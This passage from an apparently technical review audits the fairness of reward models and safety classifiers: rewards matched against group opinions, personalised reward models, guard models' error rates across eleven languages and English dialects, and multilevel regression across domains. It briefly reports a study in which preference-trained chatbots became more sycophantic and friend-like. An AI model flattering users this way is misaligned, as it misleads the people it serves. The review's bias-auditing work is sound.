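Nemotron has the second smallest gap on the study's main measure but the second largest F-statistic. Its F-statistic therefore doesn't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest, though ArmoRM's does. They based that conclusion on Nemotron and ArmoRM leading the RewardBench ranking and having the smallest gaps relative to their averages.

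### Whose opinions do rewards match?

Opinion polls provide what the abstracts lack, a record of what each group thinks. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Seven reward models scored every possible answer to each question. Elle then turned the rewards into a distribution of opinions:

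share for answer a = exp(r(a)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The study measures how well a model matches a group by calculating how far the model's distribution would have to shift along the answer scale to become the group's, then rescaling the result so that 1 is a perfect match.

The overall match with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, which the study also used, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. But the models tended to match the same groups better than others. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some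 religious groups and people with strong political views were among the worst matched.

The ranking might be consistent because the reward models score the answers almost equally, rather than because they favor the same opinions. Nearly equal scores produce an almost even distribution, which is closer to the answers of a divided group than to those of a united one. For example, if a model gives each of three ordered answers a third, its match is 0.95 with a group that splits 40, 30 and 30 percent, but only 0.65 with one that splits 80, 10 and 10. People with strong political views probably agree with one another more than most groups do, so they would match such a model poorly. Comparing each reward model with an even distribution would show how much of the ranking this explains.

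The study comes close to measuring differential validity because it compares the rewards with a separate criterion for each group. But reward models learn which answers people consider better, and someone may rate a balanced answer above one that states their own opinion. Some inequality is unavoidable, because a single set of rewards can't fully match every group when groups disagree.

Elle's test on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, avoids this problem because each question has a correct answer. When a question gives too little information, the correct answer is "can't tell". All seven models showed differential validity for the people a text is about, as they were less accurate on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. Their errors differed, as Beaver never chose "can't tell", while the smallest Pythia model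 tended towards it.

Elle also tried prompting the models to represent a particular group. One prompt described a person from the group, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third gave a survey question about the trait that defines the group and its answer. The prompts had very little effect on how well the models matched the group (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and in most cases the match was better without them. On a separate test of stereotypes, the prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

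All seven models date from 2023, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the ranking of groups may not hold for current reward models. The finding about prompts has newer support, from AI judges rather than reward models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gave 23 open models the demographic profiles of human annotators on three subjective tasks. The profiles moved the models' judgements towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly when the models rated offensiveness. Without a profile, the judges best reproduced the ratings of white, college-educated annotators, whereas Elle's reward models were closest to people with less education. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of grader, and a group that one grader represents well may be represented poorly by another.

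### Users with rare preferences

Demographic groups are a crude way to sort people by what they like. Personalised reward models use each person's own past choices instead, and in principle they could serve everyone equally well. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using simulated users on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users judged answers by a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, and the minority was the 15% whose choices least matched those of the other users. In DSP, each of 500 users liked one of five styles, with 60% liking academic style, 25% business style, and 5% each of three rare styles.

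The table shows how often each method predicted the users' choices. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are existing personalised methods.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
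| Penalty for unequal results | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Extra weight for the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO, the study's own method, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce those models' margins. It requires users' group labels only during training. Even with PAFO, accuracy on Personal-LLM was 16 points lower for the minority than for the majority.

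The standard reward model's low accuracy on DSP is not a sign of poor training. Each pair there sets the user's favourite style against one of the other four, chosen at random. A shared reward that ranked the styles by popularity would correctly predict all of the academic users' choices and 75% of the business users', but on average only 25% of the choices by users with rare preferences. The standard model got 31.5%. The results for VPL and GPO are more surprising, because both are supposed to adapt to each user. VPL scored slightly lower than the standard model and GPO only about 2 points higher, and both did worse than the standard model for the minority on Personal-LLM.

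These results measure differential validity. Zhao and colleagues also report a slope from regressing each user's accuracy on how widely other users share that person's preferences, which is different from the slope in Cleary's test. The standard model's slope of 0.77 on Personal-LLM means that if one user's preferences are 10 points more common than another's, the model is on average about 8 points more accurate for the first user. A reward model that learns what most people like will almost inevitably have a positive slope.

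Simulated users probably differ from each other more than real people do. In Personal-LLM, the settings put nearly all of each simulated user's weight on one of the ten reward models, and the users never choose carelessly. Each user also compares only the answers it scores highest and lowest out of eight, so its choices are easy to predict once its standard is known. Kirk and colleagues compared another kind of simulated user with real people by having GPT-4o play each PRISM participant and rank four chatbots. GPT-4o did poorly, picking the participant's actual favourite 32% of the time when it held its own conversations and 40% when it read the participant's, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own numerical ratings identified their favourite 69% of the time.

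*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model on real users' choices. The model uses three of a person's past choices to write a description of what that person seems to want, then scores new answers against it. It correctly predicted 65.3% of choices in a version of PRISM with 720 users. Zhang and colleagues also grouped the descriptions into clusters of similar preferences, and accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across clusters.

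Chance could explain that wide range, because many of the clusters were small. Half had no more than 105 comparisons, and the smallest had 18. With 105 comparisons and a true accuracy of 65%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The standard deviation between clusters was 4.0 points, so these figures give no reason to think that P-GenRM serves some clusters worse than others. They compare accuracy across kinds of preference, as the model itself described them, and don't show whether it works equally well for women and men or for people in different countries.

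Large clusters had no advantage either. P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.2% when every cluster counted equally, almost the same as its accuracy over all choices. For a standard reward model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 60.6% and 63.4%, which suggests that it predicted common kinds of preference somewhat better than rare ones. This is the same direction as in the simulations, but the difference is about 3 points rather than 30 or more. (The two comparisons aren't equivalent, since the clusters may mix people whose choices differ a good deal.)

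Kirk and colleagues' experiment also suggests that real users differ less than simulated ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated a chatbot trained on everyone's preferences 4.3 points higher than one without this training. Training that also adapted to each participant added only another 1.5 points, though limited data about each person may have kept this second gain small.

A person's demographics are even less useful than their past choices for predicting their preferences. When Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge the demographics of PRISM users, its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 53.0%, which is within the margin of error. Showing it their past choices raised accuracy to 56.2%. The weak predictive value of demographics may partly explain why Elle's demographic prompts had so little effect.

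Annotators may choose different responses because they interpret the criterion differently, even if they want the same things. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In that case the criterion lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same thing for both annotators, and clearer instructions would help more than a personalised reward model.

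### The missing regression test

We found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that runs the full regression test on a reward model, using the reward margin to predict people's choices.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fits a regression that looks similar, with terms for race, gender and their interaction, to study reward models for images. But its outcome variable is the reward, and the study has no human ratings of the images, so the regression measures differences in average reward between groups. For example, reward models gave images of women higher scores than images of men in occupations where most workers are women, and lower scores in occupations where most are men.

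Mire, Zhao and Zhang and their colleagues all report accuracy by group, but accuracy can't replace the regression because it ignores the size of the margins. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly for two groups, but the margins are always 2 in one group and 1 in the other because the second group's answers are more alike. The reward model will be right 88% of the time in the first group and 73% in the second, even though it has no predictive bias. Groups can also have equal accuracy but different slopes, because doubling every margin for one group would change its slope but not its accuracy.

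PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, the rated answers and the raters' backgrounds, so an auditor would only need to score the answers with a reward model to run the test. Because people rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 100, the auditor could also apply Cleary's original equation, which can detect offsets between prompts. But an intercept difference would be hard to interpret if some groups give higher ratings than others. The raters were also disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking, so there would be few ratings from many other groups.

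### What happens when a model learns from unequal rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training raises a model's average reward but penalises it for moving away from the starting model. If training reached the best possible trade-off, the probability of answer y to prompt x would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Offsets shared by every answer to a prompt cancel out too, so the gaps between academic fields that Song and colleagues measured need not affect training. A penalty that applies only to dialect answers does not cancel. Suppose the starting model answers in a dialect half the time, the reward model takes 0.5 points off each of those answers, and β is 0.1. After training, the model would answer in the dialect less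 than 1% of the time.

Training can also magnify differences that a reward model measures correctly. If 60% of users prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, the correct margin is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. With the same β, a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would give blunt answers 98% of the time after training. In practice, developers stop training before this point, and a larger β weakens the effect.

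The clearest evidence of such effects comes from images. Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the reward step by step by adjusting the random noise an image generator starts from, without changing the generator. For instance, they started with noise that produced an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a photo of a doctor. When they used a reward model called HPS, 89% of the images that initially showed people who weren't white ended up showing people classified as white, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Images of white people almost always stayed white. When the researchers lowered the reward instead, images of Black, Latino and Asian people were more likely to keep their classification. A general tendency to score altered images lower couldn't explain why the changes ran mostly in one direction.

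Optimising images for a reward model called PickScore also increased the share that were sexualised, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The prompts named the person's gender but described ordinary activities, such as holding a phone. The size of the racial effect is less certain than its direction, because the researchers used CLIP to classify race and HPS is a modified version of CLIP. The experiment also optimised each image separately, so it doesn't show how much a generator would change if developers trained it on these rewards.

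There is less evidence for text. Mire, Song and Elle measured rewards but did not train chatbots on them. Mire and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, which found that preference training affected several English dialects around the world unequally but did not isolate the reward model's effect.

Kirk and colleagues trained chatbots on people's preferences, though without a separate reward model. The trained chatbots were more sycophantic by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and more inclined to act like a friend by 0.63 points. Participants tended to rate chatbots with these traits higher. The chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices treats all users alike, so people who dislike flattery will also get more of it.

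Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Three AI judges rated how well its answers suited individual users, and its average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. An untuned version with 70 billion parameters averaged 3.16. The study doesn't break these ratings down by cluster, so users with rare preferences may have gained less than the average.

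## Do safety classifiers err equally often across languages, dialects and groups?

A safety classifier can err by flagging a harmless message (a false positive) or missing a harmful one (a false negative). Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, and its detection rate is the share of harmful messages it catches. Its predictive value is the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

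On a social network, a false positive silences the writer, while a false negative leaves the people the message attacks unprotected. As an example of false positives, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, because it scored playful insults as hostile. For false negatives, it cites Amnesty International's report that Meta's moderation systems failed to deal properly with content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. If a classifier performs poorly in a language, both errors can fall on the same community, because its members write most of the messages in that language and receive much of the abuse in it.

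### Thresholds and calibration

Raising a classifier's threshold for flagging messages reduces false positives but lets more harmful messages through, and it may not remove a difference between groups. *How AI Fails* (2025) plotted one toxicity model's false-positive rate at every threshold and found a higher rate for African American English than for standard English at all but the extreme thresholds.

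A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual risk, so that 80% of messages with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured how far nine classifiers were from this ideal. They sorted each classifier's verdicts into bands by how confident it was and calculated the expected calibration error:

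ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in band m, and N is the total. The classifiers tended to be overconfident. On users' prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average error, 14.4%, but its error was 4.4% on one benchmark and 33.8% on another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the most accurate classifiers it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, whose average error was 8.75%.

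A classifier can be poorly calibrated without being biased. If 60% of messages scoring 0.8 are harmful in every group, the classifier overstates the risk of those messages equally for all groups. Two groups can also have the same calibration error when the classifier overstates risk for one and understates it for the other, because the formula ignores the sign. To find predictive bias, an auditor needs the logistic regression with group terms described earlier.

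### Why equal error rates and equal predictions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct, and an identity explains why:

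false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × detection rate

PPV is the predictive value, and p is the base rate, here the share of a group's messages that are harmful. Suppose groups A and B both have a predictive value of 0.7 and a detection rate of 0.7, but the base rate is 40% in A and 20% in B.

| Per 1,000 messages | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 280 | 140 |
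| Harmless | 600 | 800 |
| Harmless and flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 7.5% |

The classifier flags harmless messages from group A almost three times as often as those from the other group, even though a flagged message is equally likely to be harmful in either group. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and detection rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

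A classifier can have the same regression line for two groups but different error rates, as well as the reverse, which was noted earlier. Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, and in both groups 80% of messages scoring 0.8 are harmful, as are 20% of those scoring 0.2. The groups then have identical lines. If half of one group's messages score 0.8, a filter that flags messages with that score will flag 20% of the group's harmless messages and miss 20% of its harmful ones. If only a tenth of the other group's messages score 0.8, the same filter will flag about 3% of that group's harmless messages and miss 69% of its harmful ones.

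Equal lines and equal error rates can coincide at a single threshold, but not at every threshold if base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect. A gap in error rates therefore doesn't by itself show predictive bias. Auditors can rule out base rates as the cause by testing the same content in each group's language or dialect. Even then, the gap may come from differential validity, meaning that the scores carry less information about one group's messages, rather than from predictive bias.

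### Moderation in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, also tests five systems in eleven languages. Three are guard models (safety classifiers built from language models): PolyGuard, which was trained for 17 languages, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. The other two are a list of offensive words and an older kind of toxicity classifier.

The test cases come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, for which native speakers wrote or checked the texts. The 138 to 145 harmful cases in each language are implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless cases resemble hate on the surface. They include counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it, and, in English, reclaimed slurs, as in "We fought hard for queer rights."

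The table shows each guard model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. For comparison, the table also shows the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same cases. The eight other languages are Dutch, French, German, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish.

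| Measure | English | Eight other languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| AUC, Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.84 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| AUC, PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers' accuracy | 0.99 | 0.70–0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% | 40–50% | 43% | 23% |
| Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% | 23–31% | 29% | 20% |
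| Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | 61% | 59–65% | 69% | 57% |
| Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15% | 19–42% | 50% | 72% |
| Hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | 9% | 9–24% | 63% | 77% |
| Hate missed, PolyGuard | 1% | 1–6% | 16% | 40% |

All three guard models did little better than guessing in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The large Qwen3Guard had a higher average AUC than the small one in the other nine languages (0.81 versus 0.65) but was hardly better in these two, so its performance was more unequal across languages.

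All three models flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, because they flagged fewer Hindi cases overall, both hateful and harmless. An audit that reported only false positives would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about Hindi. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the Hindi hate, so a machine could read the text, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless Hindi cases.

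Over-flagging was common everywhere. The small Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of counter-speech, so people who object to abuse risk being treated like the abusers. It also flagged about 52% of reclaimed slurs, an improvement on the roughly 60% to 82% flagged by the four models tested in HateCheck in 2021. Those earlier models almost never flagged harmless profanity, such as "a great fucking idea", so they were over-flagging particular communities' words rather than swearing in general.

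The toxicity classifier gave higher scores in some languages than in others, so a single threshold produced different error rates. Its typical score for harmless cases was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed more of the hate in French (54%, compared with 25% in Portuguese) and flagged more of the harmless cases in Portuguese (58%, compared with 42% in French).

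Some of the gap between the best and worst of eleven languages will be due to chance, and the paper estimates how much by shuffling results between languages. The large Qwen3Guard's gap in missed hate was 68.6 percentage points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, and it remained significant when Hindi was excluded. Neither large model's gap in false positives on harmless cases exceeded what was expected by chance. This weakens the paper's conclusion that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers in both directions. PolyGuard did miss more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi, but its higher rate of false positives in Arabic could be due to chance.

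The number of independent cases is smaller than it seems, because the hateful cases in each language come from only about 20 templates. The cases in different languages also aren't translations of one another, so some languages may have had harder ones. In French, native speakers themselves called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. And the guard models' main job is to check conversations with chatbots, so hate speech on its own is an unusual test for them. (The paper's three authors work for or advise a company that sells harm detection, though they didn't test its products.)

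### English dialects in image-generation filters

Kim, Choi and Kim matched content more closely in their audit, *Not Safe for All* (August 2026). They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators in each of five English dialects, so every dialect had the same proportion of harmful prompts.

The table shows the results for NSFW-T, an open filter that reads the prompt. The last two columns follow from the first two.

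| Dialect | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Predictive value | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 81% | 78% |
| African American English | 88.1% | 32.4% | 72% | 78% |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 43.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Singaporean English | 74.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 76% |
| Indian English | 69.4% | 15.7% | 80% | 77% |
| Jamaican English | 73.2% | 8.0% | 89% | 83% |

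NSFW-T is stricter with African American English than with the standard language. It flags more harmless prompts but also catches more harmful ones, and its balanced accuracy is unchanged. It is much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in Chicano English, but it performs better on Jamaican English than on the standard language, so it doesn't penalise every dialect.

OpenAI's Moderation API, by contrast, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 26.9% of harmful prompts in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English, compared with 30.0% in standard English. In a smaller test, it also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German. These misses put at risk the people who see or appear in the images, who may not speak the dialect.

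A third filter, LatentGuard, caught 52.4% of harmful prompts in African American English and 37.3% in standard English. Catching a harmful prompt isn't an error, though Kim and colleagues describe the difference as over-flagging. The gap in percentage points was smaller for harmless prompts, with 8.1% flagged in African American English and 3.8% in standard English.

To check whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unusual spelling, the researchers added typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by CLIP, a language-and-image model. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so unusual spelling can't explain its results. Unusual spelling explains more of the other filters' results. Typos that changed the prompts as much as Jamaican English did lowered the detection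 rate of OpenAI's filter by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for the dialect itself.

No native speakers checked GPT-5.4's rewritten prompts, which is a weakness. When another model translated the prompts back into standard English, their meaning and toxicity had barely changed. But by CLIP similarity, the harmless Chicano English prompts were only slightly closer to their originals (0.61) than two different prompts in the same category were to each other (0.56). Chicano English had the largest rise in false positives, and its harmless prompts had also changed most by this measure, so some of the rise may come from how GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect.

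Kim and colleagues also tested whether unbalanced training data could cause such gaps. They retrained the kind of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard English and dialect prompts, keeping the total number fixed.

| Standard English in training data | Average gap in false-positive rate | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
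| 99% | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| One sixth (balanced) | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

With only standard English, average accuracy was still 95%, which would have hidden the problem. Replacing about 40 prompts, or 1% of the training data, almost eliminated the gap.

That result is encouraging, but the task was probably too easy. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from captions of ordinary photos, so a model could learn to recognise the source instead of the harm. The same language model also wrote the dialect in both the training and test prompts. The experiment shows that unbalanced data can cause a dialect gap, but not that it caused the gap in NSFW-T.

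### Flagging rates without true labels

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited four commercial classifiers, one from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Clarifai. It tested them on online comments about people of different genders, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities, and on 1,147 Reddit comments from the political left and right.

Their main measure was demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of comments flagged. They also used conditional statistical parity, which makes the same comparison only among comments that another model classified as negative towards the group. Neither measure requires knowing which comments are really harmful, whereas false-positive rates, detection rates, predictive values and calibration all do.

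All four classifiers had their largest gaps on sexual orientation. The share of comments that OpenAI's classifier flagged differed by 13.2 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and those about everyone else. Its gaps were 7.4 points for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability.

Like differences in average scores, these gaps alone don't show bias. Achara and Chhabra's "Always Fair" baseline has a gap of zero because it flags comments at random, so a zero gap doesn't show that a classifier is any good. Restricting the comparison to negative comments helps only if the model that picks them is unbiased. Both measures also ignore which group's comments the classifier flags more often.

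Google's Natural Language service had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged far more comments than the others, and a filter that flags nearly everything can't have a large gap. It flagged so many partly because its 16 categories include topics that may have nothing to do with safety. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the gaps grew for this service and shrank for Google's other classifier, Perspective. The original comments came with human toxicity labels, so a follow-up could calculate error rates for each group from the same data.

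### Law, finance and other subjects

Classifiers can also be less valid for some subjects than for others. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers in eight domains. (This benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard model in the eleven-language study.) They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as bar associations' rules on AI, and had language models write prompts that each broke a specific rule. A model then edited each prompt as little as possible to make it harmless. The harmful prompts in law involve, for example, forged documents and fabricated evidence.

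The table gives F1 scores for five of the classifiers, with detection rates in brackets.

| Classifier | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90 (86%) | 80 (74%) | 80 (84%) | 64 (55%) | 85 (90%) |
| WildGuard | 87 (77%) | 76 (64%) | 69 (65%) | 55 (50%) | 80 (86%) |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 65 (83%) | 62 (87%) | 45 (31%) | 51 (36%) | 88 (86%) |
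| LlamaGuard 4 | 59 (61%) | 57 (66%) | 34 (23%) | 39 (29%) | 84 (76%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 0 (0%) | 1 (0%) | 3 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 3 (2%) |

LlamaGuard 2 caught about the same share of harmful prompts in law as in cybersecurity, but its F1 score was much lower in law. Since half the prompts are harmful in each domain, the difference must come from false positives. With detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the formula for F1 becomes

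F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f)

LlamaGuard 2's false-positive rate works out to about 10% in cybersecurity and 92% in law. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages. Its flags were therefore right about 90% of the time in cybersecurity, but no more than about half the time in law. Its F1 score in law was 62, lower than the 67 it would have scored by flagging every prompt.

By the same formula, WildGuard flagged only about 3% of the harmless legal prompts while catching 64% of the harmful ones, so a classifier can distinguish the two at least partly. LlamaGuard 2 may have reacted to sensitive legal topics in general.

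Azure's results need a different explanation. It missed almost all harmful prompts in these five domains but caught 13% of those in messaging, so its developers probably designed it for a narrower definition of harm. A low score can therefore reflect a different policy rather than a failure at the classifier's intended job, though it still matters to someone choosing a filter for a law firm.

Differences within law are harder to interpret. WildGuard's F1 was 87 on rules from the Texas bar and 67 on rules from the Florida bar. But detection rates in some legal categories vary in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests that these categories contain only five harmful prompts each.

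### How far the studies are comparable

| Study | Source of the labels | Sample | Base rates matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* | Test writers, with checks by native speakers | In each language, 138–145 hateful cases and at least 418 harmless ones for the guard models | Not exactly, but each language has similar kinds of cases |
| Kim and colleagues | The collections that the original prompts came from | 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in each dialect | Yes, with the same prompts in every dialect |
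| Achara and Chhabra | No harm labels in the fairness measures | Comments about four kinds of identity, plus 1,147 Reddit comments | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Instructions to the models that wrote the prompts | More than 100,000 prompts and conversations | Yes, half harmful in each domain |

The dialect audit has the best evidence that a classifier treats the same content differently, though that evidence depends on how well the text was rewritten. The eleven-language study has better labels and shows the most serious failures of protection, since its gaps for Arabic and Hindi are far larger than chance would produce and native speakers could read the cases well. Of the four studies, only Achara and Chhabra's used comments that people really wrote, but its measures can't separate a classifier's errors from real differences between the comments.

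In all three studies with labels, "harmful" means what the test's creators intended. None of them checks whether the affected groups would agree, and the research on diverse safety raters suggests they sometimes would not.

None of the four studies fits a regression with group terms, so they don't show whether equal scores mean equal risk across groups. Adding such a regression would take little extra work for two of them, because the eleven-language study's results for every case are public and Kim and colleagues have released their prompts and code.

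## Does a grader that is valid in one task or language stay valid in another?

To check whether a grader works equally well in different domains, an auditor can run Cleary's test with domains as the groups. If one regression line predicts people's ratings of both recipes and legal advice, a given grader score predicts the same human rating in both. The two-group equation is enough for two domains, but twenty domains would require 19 extra intercepts and 19 extra slopes, and the equation still couldn't predict anything about a twenty-first. A multilevel regression can make predictions about a new domain because it treats the tested domains as a sample from a larger population.

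### A regression for many domains

For text i in domain j, the model is

Yᵢⱼ = (b0 + uⱼ) + (b1 + vⱼ)Xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Y is the human rating and X is the grader's score minus the overall average score. The average line has intercept b0 and slope b1, while uⱼ and vⱼ are domain j's departures from it. The model estimates three variances:

- The variance of u shows how much the meaning of an average score differs between domains. If it is large, a 6 may be good work in one domain and mediocre work in another.
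- The variance of v shows how much the slopes differ. If it is large, an extra point of score predicts a big improvement in some domains and almost none in others.
- The variance of e is the scatter of individual ratings around their own domain's line. If the scatter differs between domains, the grader can show differential validity even where the lines coincide.

Suppose that, as in the earlier worked example, texts that score 6 have an average rating of 5.8 and each extra point of score adds 0.8. Suppose also that u has a standard deviation of 0.5, v has one of 0.2, and the two are unrelated. At a score of 9, three points above average, average ratings then vary across domains with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + (3 × 0.2)²), or 0.78. In a domain nobody has checked, texts that score 9 could have an average rating from about 6.7 to 9.7.

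An auditor can't estimate this range from a validation in one domain, because measuring how much domains differ requires more than one. Even with six domains, and each domain's intercept measured perfectly, the true standard deviation across domains could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one.

Measured slopes also vary by chance, and the model subtracts this chance variation. If the measured slopes have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each has a standard error of 0.2, the standard deviation of the true slopes is √(0.25² − 0.2²) = 0.15. The model therefore pulls each domain's estimate towards the average. With these figures and an average of 0.8, it would revise a measured slope of 0.4 to about 0.66.

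The variance of u can come from the raters instead of the grader. If lawyers rate legal answers and the general public rates recipes, and lawyers are stricter, the intercepts will differ even with a perfect grader. Having some raters work in both domains helps separate the two explanations. When reward models are tested on pairs of answers, the intercepts cancel out, as they did for groups of users, and only the slopes can vary.

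### Bias that varied between colleges

College admissions provide a precedent for expecting such variation. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (2016), asked whether predictive bias was the same at 176 American colleges. In the notation above, the model they needed has a group term as well:

Y = (b0 + u) + (b1 + v)X + (b2 + w)G + (b3 + z)XG + e

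Here w is how far a college's intercept difference between two groups of students departs from the average difference, and z is the same for the slope. Aguinis and colleagues fitted a regression to each year's intake at each college, using high-school grades and three SAT sections as predictors. They then used a meta-analysis to estimate how much the coefficients vary beyond sampling error. They also allowed for range restriction, each group's share of the students, and differences in the groups' average scores. Ethnic bias and gender bias both still varied between colleges.

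Earlier research found that correlations were more stable. For example, statistical artifacts explained most of the variation among American law schools in how strongly admissions test scores correlated with grades. A grader's scores could likewise correlate about as strongly with human ratings in every domain, even if the regression lines relating the two differ between domains.

*On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (Dahlke and Sackett, 2021) appears to contradict this, finding that the long-observed differences by race and ethnicity do generalise. (Sackett has consulted for the College Board, which funded the study.) Both conclusions can be true, because the direction of a gap can generalise even when its size at any one college is uncertain. For example, if the gap between two groups' lines averages −0.2 across colleges with a standard deviation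 of 0.15, it will be negative at about 91% of colleges.

The variation may come from the colleges rather than the test. Aguinis and colleagues list possible causes that differ between colleges, including course difficulty, lenient grading of one group, and mentoring programmes. An apparent difference between groups can also come from a difference between settings. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, suggest that tests overpredict Black and Hispanic students' grades partly because many of these students attended high schools whose graduates of every race do worse in college than predicted. An audit of graders has the same problem if, say, older users mostly ask medical questions and younger users mostly ask for help with code. Including both group and domain in the regression separates their effects.

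### Reward models in different domains

RewardBench 2 reports a separate accuracy for each of its six domains. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) give these accuracies for a reward model before and after they trained it further on 4,500 pairs of answers.

| Domain | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
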